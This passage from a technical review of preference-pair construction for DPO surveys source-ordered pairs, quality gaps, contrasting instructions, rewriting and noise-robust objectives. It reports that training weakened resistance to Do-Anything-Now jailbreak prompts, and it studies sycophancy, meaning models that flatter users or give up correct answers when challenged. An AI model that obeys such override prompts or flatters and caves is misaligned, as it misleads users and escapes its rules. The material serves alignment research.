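The source of the chosen answers was weaker than the student only on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 and the student scored 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 doesn't prove that it learned from answers worse than its own. The Llama pairs are a better example. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the larger Llama scored 75.7 and the student 76.0, and training raised the student to 81.5.

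Geng and colleagues also trained on the best set using GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o disagreed with the ordering by size on a fifth of the pairs, and most of those were reversed. The resulting model scored 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from ordering by size. They attribute the difference to AlpacaEval 2, which penalizes length, because the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Paying for a judge brought no overall benefit once the two source models were fixed. The method also worked on a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which went from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own developers' judged data.

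However, training on the best Qwen set lowered the model's average safety score, entirely because the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. Its score for refusing harmful requests barely changed (96.2 before, 96.3 after), but its score on Do-Anything-Now, a collection of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules, fell from 87.7 to 62.3.

In the table, the more a set raised capability, the more it lowered safety. Four training runs are too few to establish a rule, but preference training on these prompts may weaken earlier safety training roughly in proportion to how much it changes the model, regardless of which source wrote the answers.

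### How large a gap, and between which models

To find out what determines success, Geng and colleagues made all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each pairing, they trained the same student model on up to 100,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave the average gap in score for each pairing.

The student's gains grew with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although its developers had built it quite differently. Both the cheap data and the more expensive Tülu 3 data had gaps past the point where gains level off, which helps explain why they performed equally well.

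The quality of the chosen answers mattered much less. Once the chosen source was about as good as the student, a better one added little. Training the student to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers worked better than training it to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. The student had already imitated even stronger material, however, so further imitation may have had less to add. When the chosen source was far weaker than the student, as with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pairs still helped, but less than their gap predicted.

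Only two pairings, 72 billion over 32 billion and 72 billion over 14 billion, left the student worse than it started. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good answers on both sides less likely. This seems plausible but may not be the full explanation, because 32 billion over 14 billion also pairs two models much stronger than the student and did not push it below its starting score.

For models that write out long reasoning, *Decomposing the Delta* reports a similar result with chosen answers from an even weaker source. The student was Nemotron-8B, which solves 61% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. The chosen answers came from s1-7B, which solves 18.5%, and the rejected ones from s1-3B, which solves 4.8%. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. DPO on these pairs improved the student's mathematics about as much as DPO on answers from DeepSeek-R1,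 a far stronger model. For the DeepSeek-R1 pairs, a checker had confirmed that each chosen answer was right and each rejected one wrong.

The researchers then kept s1-3B as the rejected source and replaced the chosen source with increasingly large models, up to 49 billion parameters. Performance barely changed in mathematics, the subject of all the training prompts, but it kept improving on science and programming tests as the gap between the two sources widened. A judge model rated how well each step of the reasoning followed from the one before, and the average difference between the sources' ratings grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a 5-point scale.

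The flat result in mathematics fits the plateau that Geng and colleagues found, since even the narrowest of these gaps was wide. However, the two judges' scales aren't directly comparable, and the researchers themselves attribute the result to the student already being good at mathematics, with little left to gain. The improvement on other subjects is harder to explain with a single threshold. Geng and colleagues trained on a broad mix of prompts and averaged over a broad mix of tests, so they could have missed a benefit that appears only far from the training material.

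### Which difference the model learns

A quality gap is an average over many kinds of difference. When Geng and colleagues read their Qwen pairs, they found no one way in which the larger model's answers were always better. In some mathematics pairs, only the larger model had the right answer. In some factual pairs, it gave more detail. In others, both models gave the same short answer, but the larger one added its reasoning. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement.

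*Decomposing the Delta* tested the most obvious candidate, whether the final answer is right. A single model, Nemotron-4B, wrote all the answers to 3,500 mathematics problems. The researchers built four sets of pairs from them: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Training raised the student's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the set. Right over wrong did best, but even wrong over right gave a small gain.

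The researchers conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, and only part from the final answer. This is a reasonable guess for the sets in which both answers are right or both are wrong, but it fits the wrong-over-right set much less well. Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer usually contains a bad step, so in most of those pairs the chosen reasoning should also have been worse. If training helped anyway, something other than the intended difference must have caused the improvement.

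DPO on this kind of text may help a little whichever answer is marked as chosen, perhaps by making the student's format or length more regular. Selection may also explain the gains, which range only from 0.8 to 1.9 points. The researchers kept the best-performing checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each run, which biases every result upward. If either explanation is right, the 1.1-point difference between the best and worst sets is a better guide to the value of correct labels than the gain over the starting model.

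The same researchers asked a judge model to rate every pair from s1-32B and s1-3B on five aspects of reasoning, then trained only on the pairs with the largest gaps. The 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps on any one aspect did about as well as all 16,500, and selecting by how well the steps connected worked most reliably. They compared these selections with the full set and with no training, but not with 5,000 random pairs, so the result may partly be due to 5,000 pairs being enough. Selecting pairs this way also requires a judge, which ordering by source was meant to avoid.

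Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, went further and removed every right answer from the training data. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, a proposed path of length 8 is wrong, but less wrong than one of length 11. They used four tasks where wrongness could be measured in some such way: shortest paths, knowledge puzzles with three blanks to fill, commonsense questions, and short biographies that a program could check for factual support. Language models wrote the answers and judged which of two wrong answers was less wrong. The best method had GPT-4o score the answers and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score differences. Its labels were right 70.9% of the time.

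Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers for each setting. Averaged over the four tasks and all the labelling methods, the share of correct answers rose by 4.5 percentage points. On shortest paths it rose from 14.2% to 30.3% in the best case. The remaining wrong answers also became less wrong, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Because every chosen answer was wrong, these results are stronger evidence than a small rise in a benchmark average that the model learned to give better answers than the chosen ones. But the tests were small, with only about 60 questions for most of the tasks.

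Right answers still helped where the model could produce them. On the knowledge puzzles, training on right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5%, while training on pairs of wrong answers raised it to 62.7% at best. On shortest paths, pairs of wrong answers did better. The model rarely solved those problems, so the right answers probably came mostly from the easier ones.

Surprisingly, label accuracy had almost no correlation (0.002) with the rise in correct answers across tasks and methods. On shortest paths, using its own answers, the model reached 18.2% accuracy with perfect labels and 29.2% with labels that were right about 65% of the time. The less accurate labels came from the method that kept only pairs with large score differences, so the wide gap may have made up for the errors. With so few test questions, chance may also have played a part.

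Together with GPT-4o's relabelling of the Tülu pairs, these results suggest that preference training tolerates many backwards pairs. This could be because the errors cancel, or because the labels matter little and training helps for some other reason. The reversed and equal pairs in Geng and colleagues' controlled tests are evidence against the second explanation in those settings, but the wrong-over-right pairs in mathematics support it. Which explanation holds probably varies by task. A gain after training on source-ordered pairs is therefore only weak evidence that the model learned the difference the developer intended.

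### Failures and uses in released models

Curci and colleagues tried to reproduce the full-scale result and could not. They took the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model, and replaced its answers, which had come from many models and a judge, with answers from one larger and one smaller model. They also trained six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B. The original data improved every student on average, but the Qwen3 pairs made half of them worse and helped the rest much less or not at all. For OLMo2-1B, the original data added 4.80 points on four benchmarks, while pairs ordered by source changed the average by −0.14 across several choices of sources.

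During training, the students fitted the labels of the source-ordered pairs about 27 percentage points better than those of the judged pairs, but gained less from them. Curci and colleagues conclude that the students were learning to recognize which model had written an answer. The ranking identity implies that this can happen when two sources differ in more than quality.

These failures are puzzling because Geng and colleagues succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same OLMo 2 family. Some probably occurred because a 1-billion-parameter student trained to prefer Gemma 2 27B's responses to Gemma 2 9B's is in much the same position as an 8-billion-parameter student trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to a 32-billion-parameter model's. But that doesn't explain the failures with pairs whose rejected responses came from Qwen3 0.6B.

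The treatment of very long answers may also have mattered. Curci and colleagues discarded every answer that reached the length limit, while Geng and colleagues seem to have kept theirs. If many of those were repetitive, as they suspect, their students may have learned partly to avoid rambling, which Curci and colleagues' filter would have prevented. The two teams' chosen answers also differed in length from the rejected ones in opposite directions. Those from the larger Qwen 2.5 model were shorter on average, while those from Qwen3 4B were longer in 82% of pairs. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

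*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. Training Qwen3-8B on pairs that ranked a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers above those of a 3-billion-parameter one lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts. The paper also checked labels by model size against known answers. On reasoning tasks, exactly one answer matched the key in only about a fifth of pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong in the others. The larger model was right in about two thirds of that fifth. Out of 100 reasoning pairs, then, about 13 had the right order, 7 were backwards, and 80 had no known order. On tasks that involve using tools, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. These figures show why 80% agreement with a judge shouldn't be quoted as though it applied to every task.

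Developers of released models have mostly used the method alongside judged data. *Olmo 3* reports that its developers first tried updating their older judged dataset with answers from better models, and found no improvement. They got better results once they designed the judged pairs to have a large gap in quality between the two answers. This makes sense if the gap matters more than the quality of the chosen answer, since answers that all come from strong models differ too little for the student to learn much from comparing them.

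The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model learned from 125,000 source-ordered pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. Its developers report that the two main kinds of data improved different skills and that combining them worked better overall. They also found that the best number of source-ordered pairs differed from task to task, so a developer can't simply train on as many as the sources can produce.

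### Choosing the two sources

For capability, these results suggest starting with a chosen source that is about as good as the student at the task. A much weaker one can still work, as s1-7B did, but the student may gain less. The rejected source should be worse than the chosen one by at least half a point on a 5-point scale, and it shouldn't be much better than the student. A wider gap is worth trying when the aim is to improve performance on tasks unlike the training prompts. The half-point threshold comes from one student and one family of models, so a small trial run is a better guide. All the controlled comparisons used students with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear whether the same limits apply to much larger ones.

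Measuring the gap between the two models requires scoring a sample of answers from each, which is easy in mathematics. A developer who can't grade the answers has to extrapolate from easier tasks which model is better and by how much.

The evidence is mostly about capability because capability is convenient to study. Tests with answer keys show which source model is better and whether the student improved. Within a model family, size also predicts capability well enough to label the pairs. There is no comparable rule for honesty or resistance to manipulation, and the larger model is sometimes worse in these respects.

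The most direct evidence on an alignment property comes from Blank and colleagues, who studied how readily models give up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions and followed each with 11 kinds of objection, from "Are you sure?" to a flat demand for a correction. Qwen3 32B, which supplies the chosen responses in the Olmo 3 pairs, gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on pairs from different combinations of nine models. The DPO formula would suggest predicting a student's rate from the logarithm of the ratio between its two sources' rates, and this quantity accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The effect also appeared in Tülu-3-8B, where pairs from the same two Qwen models more than doubled the rate, while the original judged data had slightly lowered it.

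Before preference training, the student gave way about 12% of the time. Training on the Olmo 3 pairs in their original order raised this to 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the pairs, so that the smaller model's answers were the chosen ones, the rate was only 0.6%. So source-ordered pairs can greatly improve an alignment property when the sources are in the right order for it. But the reversed pairs also favor a far less capable model, and would presumably make the student worse at much else. A developer who wants to improve both the alignment property and capability needs two sources, one of which is better on both, or a way of building pairs that keeps one difference and removes the other.

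## Building pairs so that unwanted differences cancel

Any two models differ in many ways, and a student trained on their answers can learn any of those differences. Experimenters in other fields handle this by pairing. A dermatologist testing a cream might put it on one arm of each patient and a plain cream on the other. The patient's age, diet and genes affect both arms, so their effects cancel when the dermatologist compares the two. To do the same with preference pairs, a developer keeps the prompt and the model that writes the answers the same, and varies only the behavior that the student should learn.

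### What pairing removes

Let $A$ be some property of the chosen answer, such as its length, and $B$ the same property of the rejected one. The variance of the difference, which measures how much it changes from pair to pair, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of $A$ and $B$, and $\rho$ is their correlation, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. Suppose both standard deviations equal $\sigma$. For answers to unrelated prompts, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2$. For answers to the same prompt, $\rho$ might be 0.5, because a complicated question lengthens both answers, and the variance falls to $\sigma^2$. A hundred of these pairs give as precise an estimate of the average difference as 200 unmatched pairs.

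The saving is much larger when the correlation is higher. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy of 100 households with and without a universal basic income. Both versions started from the same random seed, the number that determines every chance event in a run, and their outcomes had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison of 44 runs, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same runs as unrelated gave an interval that included zero. Pairing would have made the estimate less precise if the correlation had been negative, but a negative correlation is unlikely between two answers to one prompt.

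Pairing removes only what the two answers share, so a difference that always accompanies the wanted one remains and can even become easier to learn. Suppose less flattering answers are 40 words shorter on average, because they leave out the compliments, and that lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words. If the two answers respond to unrelated prompts, the less flattering one is shorter about 61% of the time. If they respond to the same prompt and their lengths have a correlation of 0.8, it is shorter about 74% of the time. Pairing removes variation that obscured the difference in length, which makes length a better clue to which answer was chosen.

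### Keeping the two answers similar

One way to limit unwanted differences is to make the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the model they were training, Llama 3 8B, answer 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo then made small revisions to each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and the revision became the chosen answer. For comparison, they also had GPT-4-turbo write chosen answers from scratch. The two answers in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens when the chosen one was a revision, and 24% when it was written from scratch.

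D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets on these prompts, and the revised pairs produced the best student. Training on these pairs with an objective they designed closed 45% of the gap between the student and GPT-4-turbo on MixEval-Hard, a broad test of ability. They attribute most of the benefit to the similarity of the two answers in each pair. But even a small revision can introduce the reviser's habits. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital.

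Making the two answers in a pair more similar helps only if they still differ in the way we want. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) rated each pair by dividing the gap in a reward model's scores by the total difference between the answers, measured by the number of edits and the difference in log-probability. A dataset's average ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with the student's improvement, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Training Llama 2 7B on pairs picked by this ratio from its own answers to each prompt raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.6% to 22.4%. Training on the most similar answers, regardless of reward, raised it to only 14.8%.

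But a reward model is a judge, and the cases that matter most here are those where no judge is reliable. The constructions below instead rank answers by how they were produced.

### Contrasting instructions

The simplest construction gives one model two opposite instructions. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) inserted a short description of the assistant just before its reply, for example calling it harmless for one answer and harmful for the other. LLaMA, with 7 or 30 billion parameters, wrote both answers, and the researchers always labeled the one written under the good description as preferred. They trained a preference model on these pairs and used it to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by reinforcement learning.

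Here the instruction determines which output in a pair is ranked higher, so any other difference it causes between the outputs is unwanted. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the two wordings of the instruction as similar as possible, and suggest that this often matters more than making the contrast strong. They used 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, three for story outlines and one for helpfulness.

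The method was compared with a baseline in which LLaMA wrote two answers to the same prompt and then judged which was better. With the 7-billion-parameter model supplying the data, GPT-4 found the student trained on contrasting instructions less harmful in 84.8% of 1,000 comparisons. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the figure was 60.3%. For story outlines, GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the larger model's own judgments, but human raters did not.

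A second test kept the contrasting pairs but had LLaMA relabel them by reading the answers. GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the original labels in 86.0% of comparisons on harmlessness with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but in only 54.6% with the 30-billion-parameter version. The smaller model seems to have been able to behave well or badly on request before it could reliably tell the difference. That is encouraging for alignment, where a model may be able to produce a contrast in behavior that no available judge can grade. The drop at the larger size also suggests that the advantage of the original labels shrinks as judges improve.

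The preference models agreed with people's judgments of harmlessness on only 52.4% of test pairs at the smaller size and 55.9% at the larger. The test pairs were ordinary answers that contrasted less than the training pairs, but the low agreement still suggests that the models had learned something rather different from what people meant by harmless.

The other problem is that similar instructions don't guarantee similar answers. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, a model trained by imitation replied, "The light bulb." The student trained to prefer helpful answers wrote five sentences and credited him with the video camera, which he did not invent. In nearly every pair, the model told to be helpful presumably writes a longer answer than the one told to be unhelpful.

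A more recent method shows the benefit of using many contrasts. *RLCSD* (2026) compares how strongly a model favors each token of an answer with a correct hint and with a wrong one. The comparison should count for correct answers and against wrong ones. For wrong answers, using a single wrong hint gave a signal in the wrong direction 51% of the time, because the hint often contained a different kind of mistake from the answer. Averaging over several wrong hints cut this to under 8%. A single pair of phrases for "helpful" and "unhelpful" similarly covers only a few of the ways an answer can be unhelpful.

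### A written character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to take on a whole character rather than a single trait. The researchers described each of 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and sycophantic ones, in roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers with these statements in its instructions, and the model being trained, the student, wrote the rejected answers without them. After DPO on these pairs, the student wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character and was then trained to imitate them.

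The two sides of these pairs differ in author as well as character, so a student could learn GLM's general style along with the character. Maiya and colleagues asked three students to choose between about 150 traits before and after training. With the loving character, the average correlation between the students' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The researchers interpret this as convergence on the character, but all three students also had the same teacher, and the same GLM model judged which traits their answers showed.

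Comparing characters with one another avoids much of this problem, because GLM was the teacher model for all of them. Training for the loving character made Llama 3.1 8B less inclined to be arrogant, while training for a malicious character changed it in roughly the opposite direction. A classifier was also used to identify which of the 11 characters had written a reply, after an earlier turn in the ordinary assistant's voice. It scored between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the full training, where 1 is perfect. GLM's style can't explain these scores, because it doesn't distinguish one character from another.

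Scores on five standard tests of ability mostly changed little for the loving character and one devoted to human flourishing. They fell more for the malicious character, probably because its statements encouraged misleading advice. The answers in each pair would have fewer unwanted differences if GLM wrote both, one with the character and one without. But the rejected answers would then no longer come from the student, so they wouldn't show what it currently does wrong.

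### Ranking behavior by added noise

Robotics researchers had found another way to rank behavior without a judge. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained a model to copy mediocre demonstrations of Atari games and simulated robot tasks. They then replaced a growing share of the model's actions with random ones. Their method, D-REX, assumes that more noise makes performance worse on average, so it ranks attempts with less noise higher. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train a new player.

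Anything equally common at every noise level doesn't help explain the ranking, so training doesn't push the reward model to reward it. The new player beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On a simulated running robot, it scored 973, against 188 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5, against 14 for the best demonstration.

Noise also usually shortens the game, because a clumsy player dies sooner. To check whether D-REX had learned only to survive, Brown and colleagues trained other players to earn one point for every moment they stayed alive. D-REX did better than these players on every Atari game except Pong, so it had usually learned more than survival. For language models, a developer could degrade answers in increasing amounts and rank them in the same way. But noise damages almost everything about an answer, so this method is better suited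 to teaching general competence than a single trait such as honesty.

Later work replaces the added noise with differences that already exist between people. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, used demonstrators whose skill nobody had measured. They trained a classifier to predict which demonstrator had produced each action, and converted its predictions into the probability that the action was good. This is the setting of the ranking identity with more than two sets, except that the share of good actions in each set is unknown. The method alternates between estimating these shares and scoring the actions.

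As with two sets, the data alone can't show which kind of action is good, so an expert has to label at least one example. On simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as methods trained only on the good actions, even when good actions made up only 5–15% of each demonstrator's data. Like the ranking identity, the method assumes that the sets differ only in their shares of good and bad items. People with recognizable habits would violate this assumption.

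### Rewriting an answer twice

Rewriting promises the closest match of all, because a language model can take an existing answer and change one attribute. The difficulty is that it also changes other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found a way to make these side effects cancel when measuring how a reward model responds to an attribute. The method has five steps:

1. Take an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and note whether it has the attribute, such as a positive tone.
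2. Have a language model rewrite it to reverse the attribute and change nothing else. Call the result $y'$.
3. Have the same model rewrite $y'$ to restore the attribute. Call this $y''$.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model $R$. If the original had the attribute, the effect is $R(x,y'') - R(x,y')$. If it didn't, reverse the signs.
5. Average the effect over many answers.

The obvious shortcut is to stop after one rewrite and use $R(x,y) - R(x,y')$. But GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, nearly always corrects spelling mistakes as well, so the shortcut compares a misspelled text with a corrected one. After two rewrites, both texts have corrected spelling. Two examples from Reber and colleagues, scored by different reward models, show the effect:

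| Attribute | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Reply has a positive tone | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.014 |

The film review had deliberate misspellings. With one rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by two points, though it shouldn't matter. In the second row, the original reply was a question about what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o explained what the company Task Rabbit does instead of just making the question sound more positive. That explanation remained in the second rewrite, so more than half of the apparent effect of a positive tone disappeared.

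In a test of this on many texts, misspellings were added only to reviews that began with a vowel. As more misspellings were added, the estimate from one rewrite and a simple comparison of average scores both moved further below zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero. Another test measured the effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to tone. The estimate from one rewrite did fairly well, but unlike the estimate from two rewrites, it drifted as long reviews became more likely to be positive.

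On several leading reward models, the simple comparison showed much larger effects of length than the method with two rewrites did. Some of the apparent length bias in reward models may therefore come from longer answers being better in other ways. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about 60 dollars, so adding the second rewrite is cheap.

The proof that the method is unbiased needs two assumptions. First, the side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting spelling satisfies this, but a model violates it if it adds a sentence whenever it makes an answer more flattering and removes one whenever it makes an answer less flattering. The two rewrites still differ in length, and the estimate includes the effect of that difference. Second, the side effects must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. The second assumption would fail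 if a reward model penalized spelling mistakes more heavily in positive reviews than in negative ones.

The attribute also has to make sense for the text. When GPT-4o had to twice rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes, it ended up asking whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square."

### Training on rewritten pairs

Reber and colleagues used rewrites to measure reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train reward models, with a method called Crome. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The better version becomes the chosen answer. Crome rewrites the answer only once, so the side effects of rewriting remain in the pair.

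Crome deals with them by adding pairs that should end in a tie. It takes two answers and puts them under an unrelated question. Neither is now of any use, but they still differ in length, format and style. For these pairs the training loss is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Suppose the improved answers also tend to be longer. A reward model could then fit the ordinary pairs by rewarding either accuracy or length, but rewarding length would raise its loss on the ties.

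On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the right answer, a model based on Gemma 2 9B scored 81.2% after ordinary training and 87.8% with Crome. Its scores rose by 8 to 10 points in safety, reasoning and the harder conversation tests, and barely changed on the easier ones. Crome did slightly worse than RRM, an earlier method for making reward models robust, on some of the conversation tests. On a version of the benchmark that altered texts without changing their meaning, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. The ties contributed to this result, since every version with ties did better than rewritten pairs alone.

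Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 32 answers, and GPT-4 preferred Crome's choices about twice as often as those of an ordinary reward model. They did not train a language model against the reward, which would be a harder test because training can produce answers unlike any in the reward model's data.

### A worked design for less flattery

These methods can be combined to make a model flatter its users less, where flattery means praising a user's work more than it deserves. Giving in when a user objects is a different behavior and would need its own pairs. The design below is untested as a whole, and its numbers are illustrative.

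Each prompt is a request for feedback on one of 2,000 essays that teachers have already graded, half of them strong and half weak. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. If every essay were weak, the student model could learn to criticize everything.

**Instructions.** For the chosen answer, tell the model to praise only what deserves it. For the rejected answer, use nearly the same words but tell it to praise the essay whatever its quality. The fair answer will then be the less positive one in almost every pair, even for strong essays, so the student might still learn to be negative. To prevent this, half of the rejected answers should instead be unfairly harsh:

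| Essay | Chosen answer | Rejected answer, first half | Rejected answer, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Explains what makes it good | Calls it a masterpiece | Invents serious faults |
| Weak | Names its main faults and any strengths | Calls it excellent | Finds nothing of value |

A positive tone is now no more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, but the chosen answer's praise always fits the essay better. The drawback is that only half of the pairs are directly about flattery. The instructions come in eight versions, assigned at random, so that no single wording dominates. The developer removes them before training, so the student's prompt contains only the user's request.

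Four models generate 8,000 pairs in total, and both answers in a pair come from the same model, so knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't help identify the chosen one. But each model has its own way of being candid. One might begin with "Honestly", while another might list faults in bullet points. If these habits are unrelated, averaging over four models halves their typical size. Adding more pairs from the same four models would not reduce them further.

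**Length.** To match lengths, a developer can ask for about 150 words on both sides, generate four answers for each, and pair two of similar length, one from each side. The chosen answer should be the longer one in half of the pairs. Matching can create a new difference, though, because a fair answer has to include something else, perhaps extra advice, to be as long as a flattering one. Someone should read a sample of the selected pairs to see what was added.

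The training data can also include ties, which are pairs of equally fair answers that differ in length or format. Under DPO, including each pair twice, once in each order, has the same effect as Crome's loss for ties. Crome creates ties by matching a pair of answers with an unrelated question, but that would be a poor choice here. An answer that flatters the user still does so when the question changes, so labeling the pair a tie would teach the student that flattery doesn't matter.

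The order of the two answers doesn't matter in DPO, which computes the probability of each answer separately. It can matter when a judge reads both answers together to check the pairs, because judges may favor one position. The developer should show the judge each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change, as Maiya and colleagues did when comparing the coherence of answers.

Before training, people should check a few hundred pairs against the teachers' grades to estimate the flip rate, separately for strong and weak essays. The developer should also count features such as hedges, apologies and bullet points on each side of the pairs. If all four models hedge more when told to be fair, neither pairing nor averaging will remove the difference, and the student will probably learn to hedge more.

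## Choosing the training objective

Some pairs will be backwards however carefully a developer builds them. How much harm they do depends partly on the training objective, the formula that turns each pair into a loss. Most research on this assumes random error, where every pair has the same chance ε of being backwards. Source-ordered pairs may not fit that assumption, but the random case shows what each objective can and can't correct.

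### What random flips do to DPO

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful judge would prefer the first of two answers. With a flip rate of ε, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan's formula gives the probability $q$ that this answer carries the mark "chosen":

$$q = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

With unlimited data, DPO fits the margin $z$ to the log-odds $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. As long as ε is below one half, the margin shrinks but keeps its sign. For example, if $p$ is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, then $q$ is 0.74 and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

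Label flips shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. At the same 20% flip rate, the margin for a preference of 0.6 falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while the margin for 0.99 falls from 4.60 to 1.35. Even a certain preference gets a margin of only 1.39. Changing β can't undo this, because β scales all the differences by the same factor.

The ceiling comes from the weight $\sigma(-z)$ that DPO gives each pair. Once the model favors the better answers by a margin of 4, a correct pair has a weight of 0.018 and a backwards pair has a weight of 0.982. There are four correct pairs for every backwards one, but the backwards pairs' total weight is still about 14 times as large. Training therefore lowers the margin until the two totals are equal, at 1.39.

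A training objective can keep the sign of every margin and still misrank two answers that nobody compared with each other. Suppose four answers to one prompt have true rewards of 4.4, 4.0, 2.0 and 0. Judges compare the first with the last, the second with the third, and the third with the last. If a fifth of their judgments are flipped, DPO places the first answer 1.34 above the last. It places the second 0.99 above the third and the third 0.99 above the last, so the second ends up 1.97 above the last and overtakes the first. If judges compared every pair equally often, the order would be correct. Preference data usually has only two answers per prompt, so this kind of reversal could arise only when the model generalizes from one prompt to another.

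All of this assumes unlimited data. In a real dataset, each pair usually appears with only one mark, so the model gets no signal that 26% of the marks on a certain kind of pair disagree with the rest. A flexible model can lower its loss by memorizing every pair, including those marked backwards. Those pairs have the largest weights, so they influence training the most.

Nishimori and colleagues paired images of handwritten digits, gave the larger digit the higher reward, and trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs. With the logistic loss, which DPO also uses, the network picked the larger digit in 89.8% of new pairs when no training labels were flipped, 73.9% when 20% were flipped, and 58.3% when 40% were flipped. Reversing 20% or 40% of the first network's choices at random would give almost exactly the same figures. The network seems to have learned the errors and repeated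 them on new images at the same rate.

### Two corrections that need the flip rate

Write $L(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the DPO loss on one pair. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a variant called conservative DPO, or cDPO, which treats each mark as only probably right. This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a different correction, robust DPO or rDPO. Since $L(-z) - L(z) = z$, both simplify to the DPO loss plus or minus a multiple of the margin:

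$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)L(z) + \varepsilon L(-z) = L(z) + \varepsilon z$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(z) - \varepsilon L(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

The corrections work in opposite directions. cDPO penalizes large margins, so training stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 1.39 when ε is 0.2. This limits how strongly the model fits any one mislabeled pair. But it has the same effect on the average loss as flipping another 20% of the labels at random. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, a true preference of 0.9 ends up with a margin of 0.59, rather than the 1.05 it would have without the correction.

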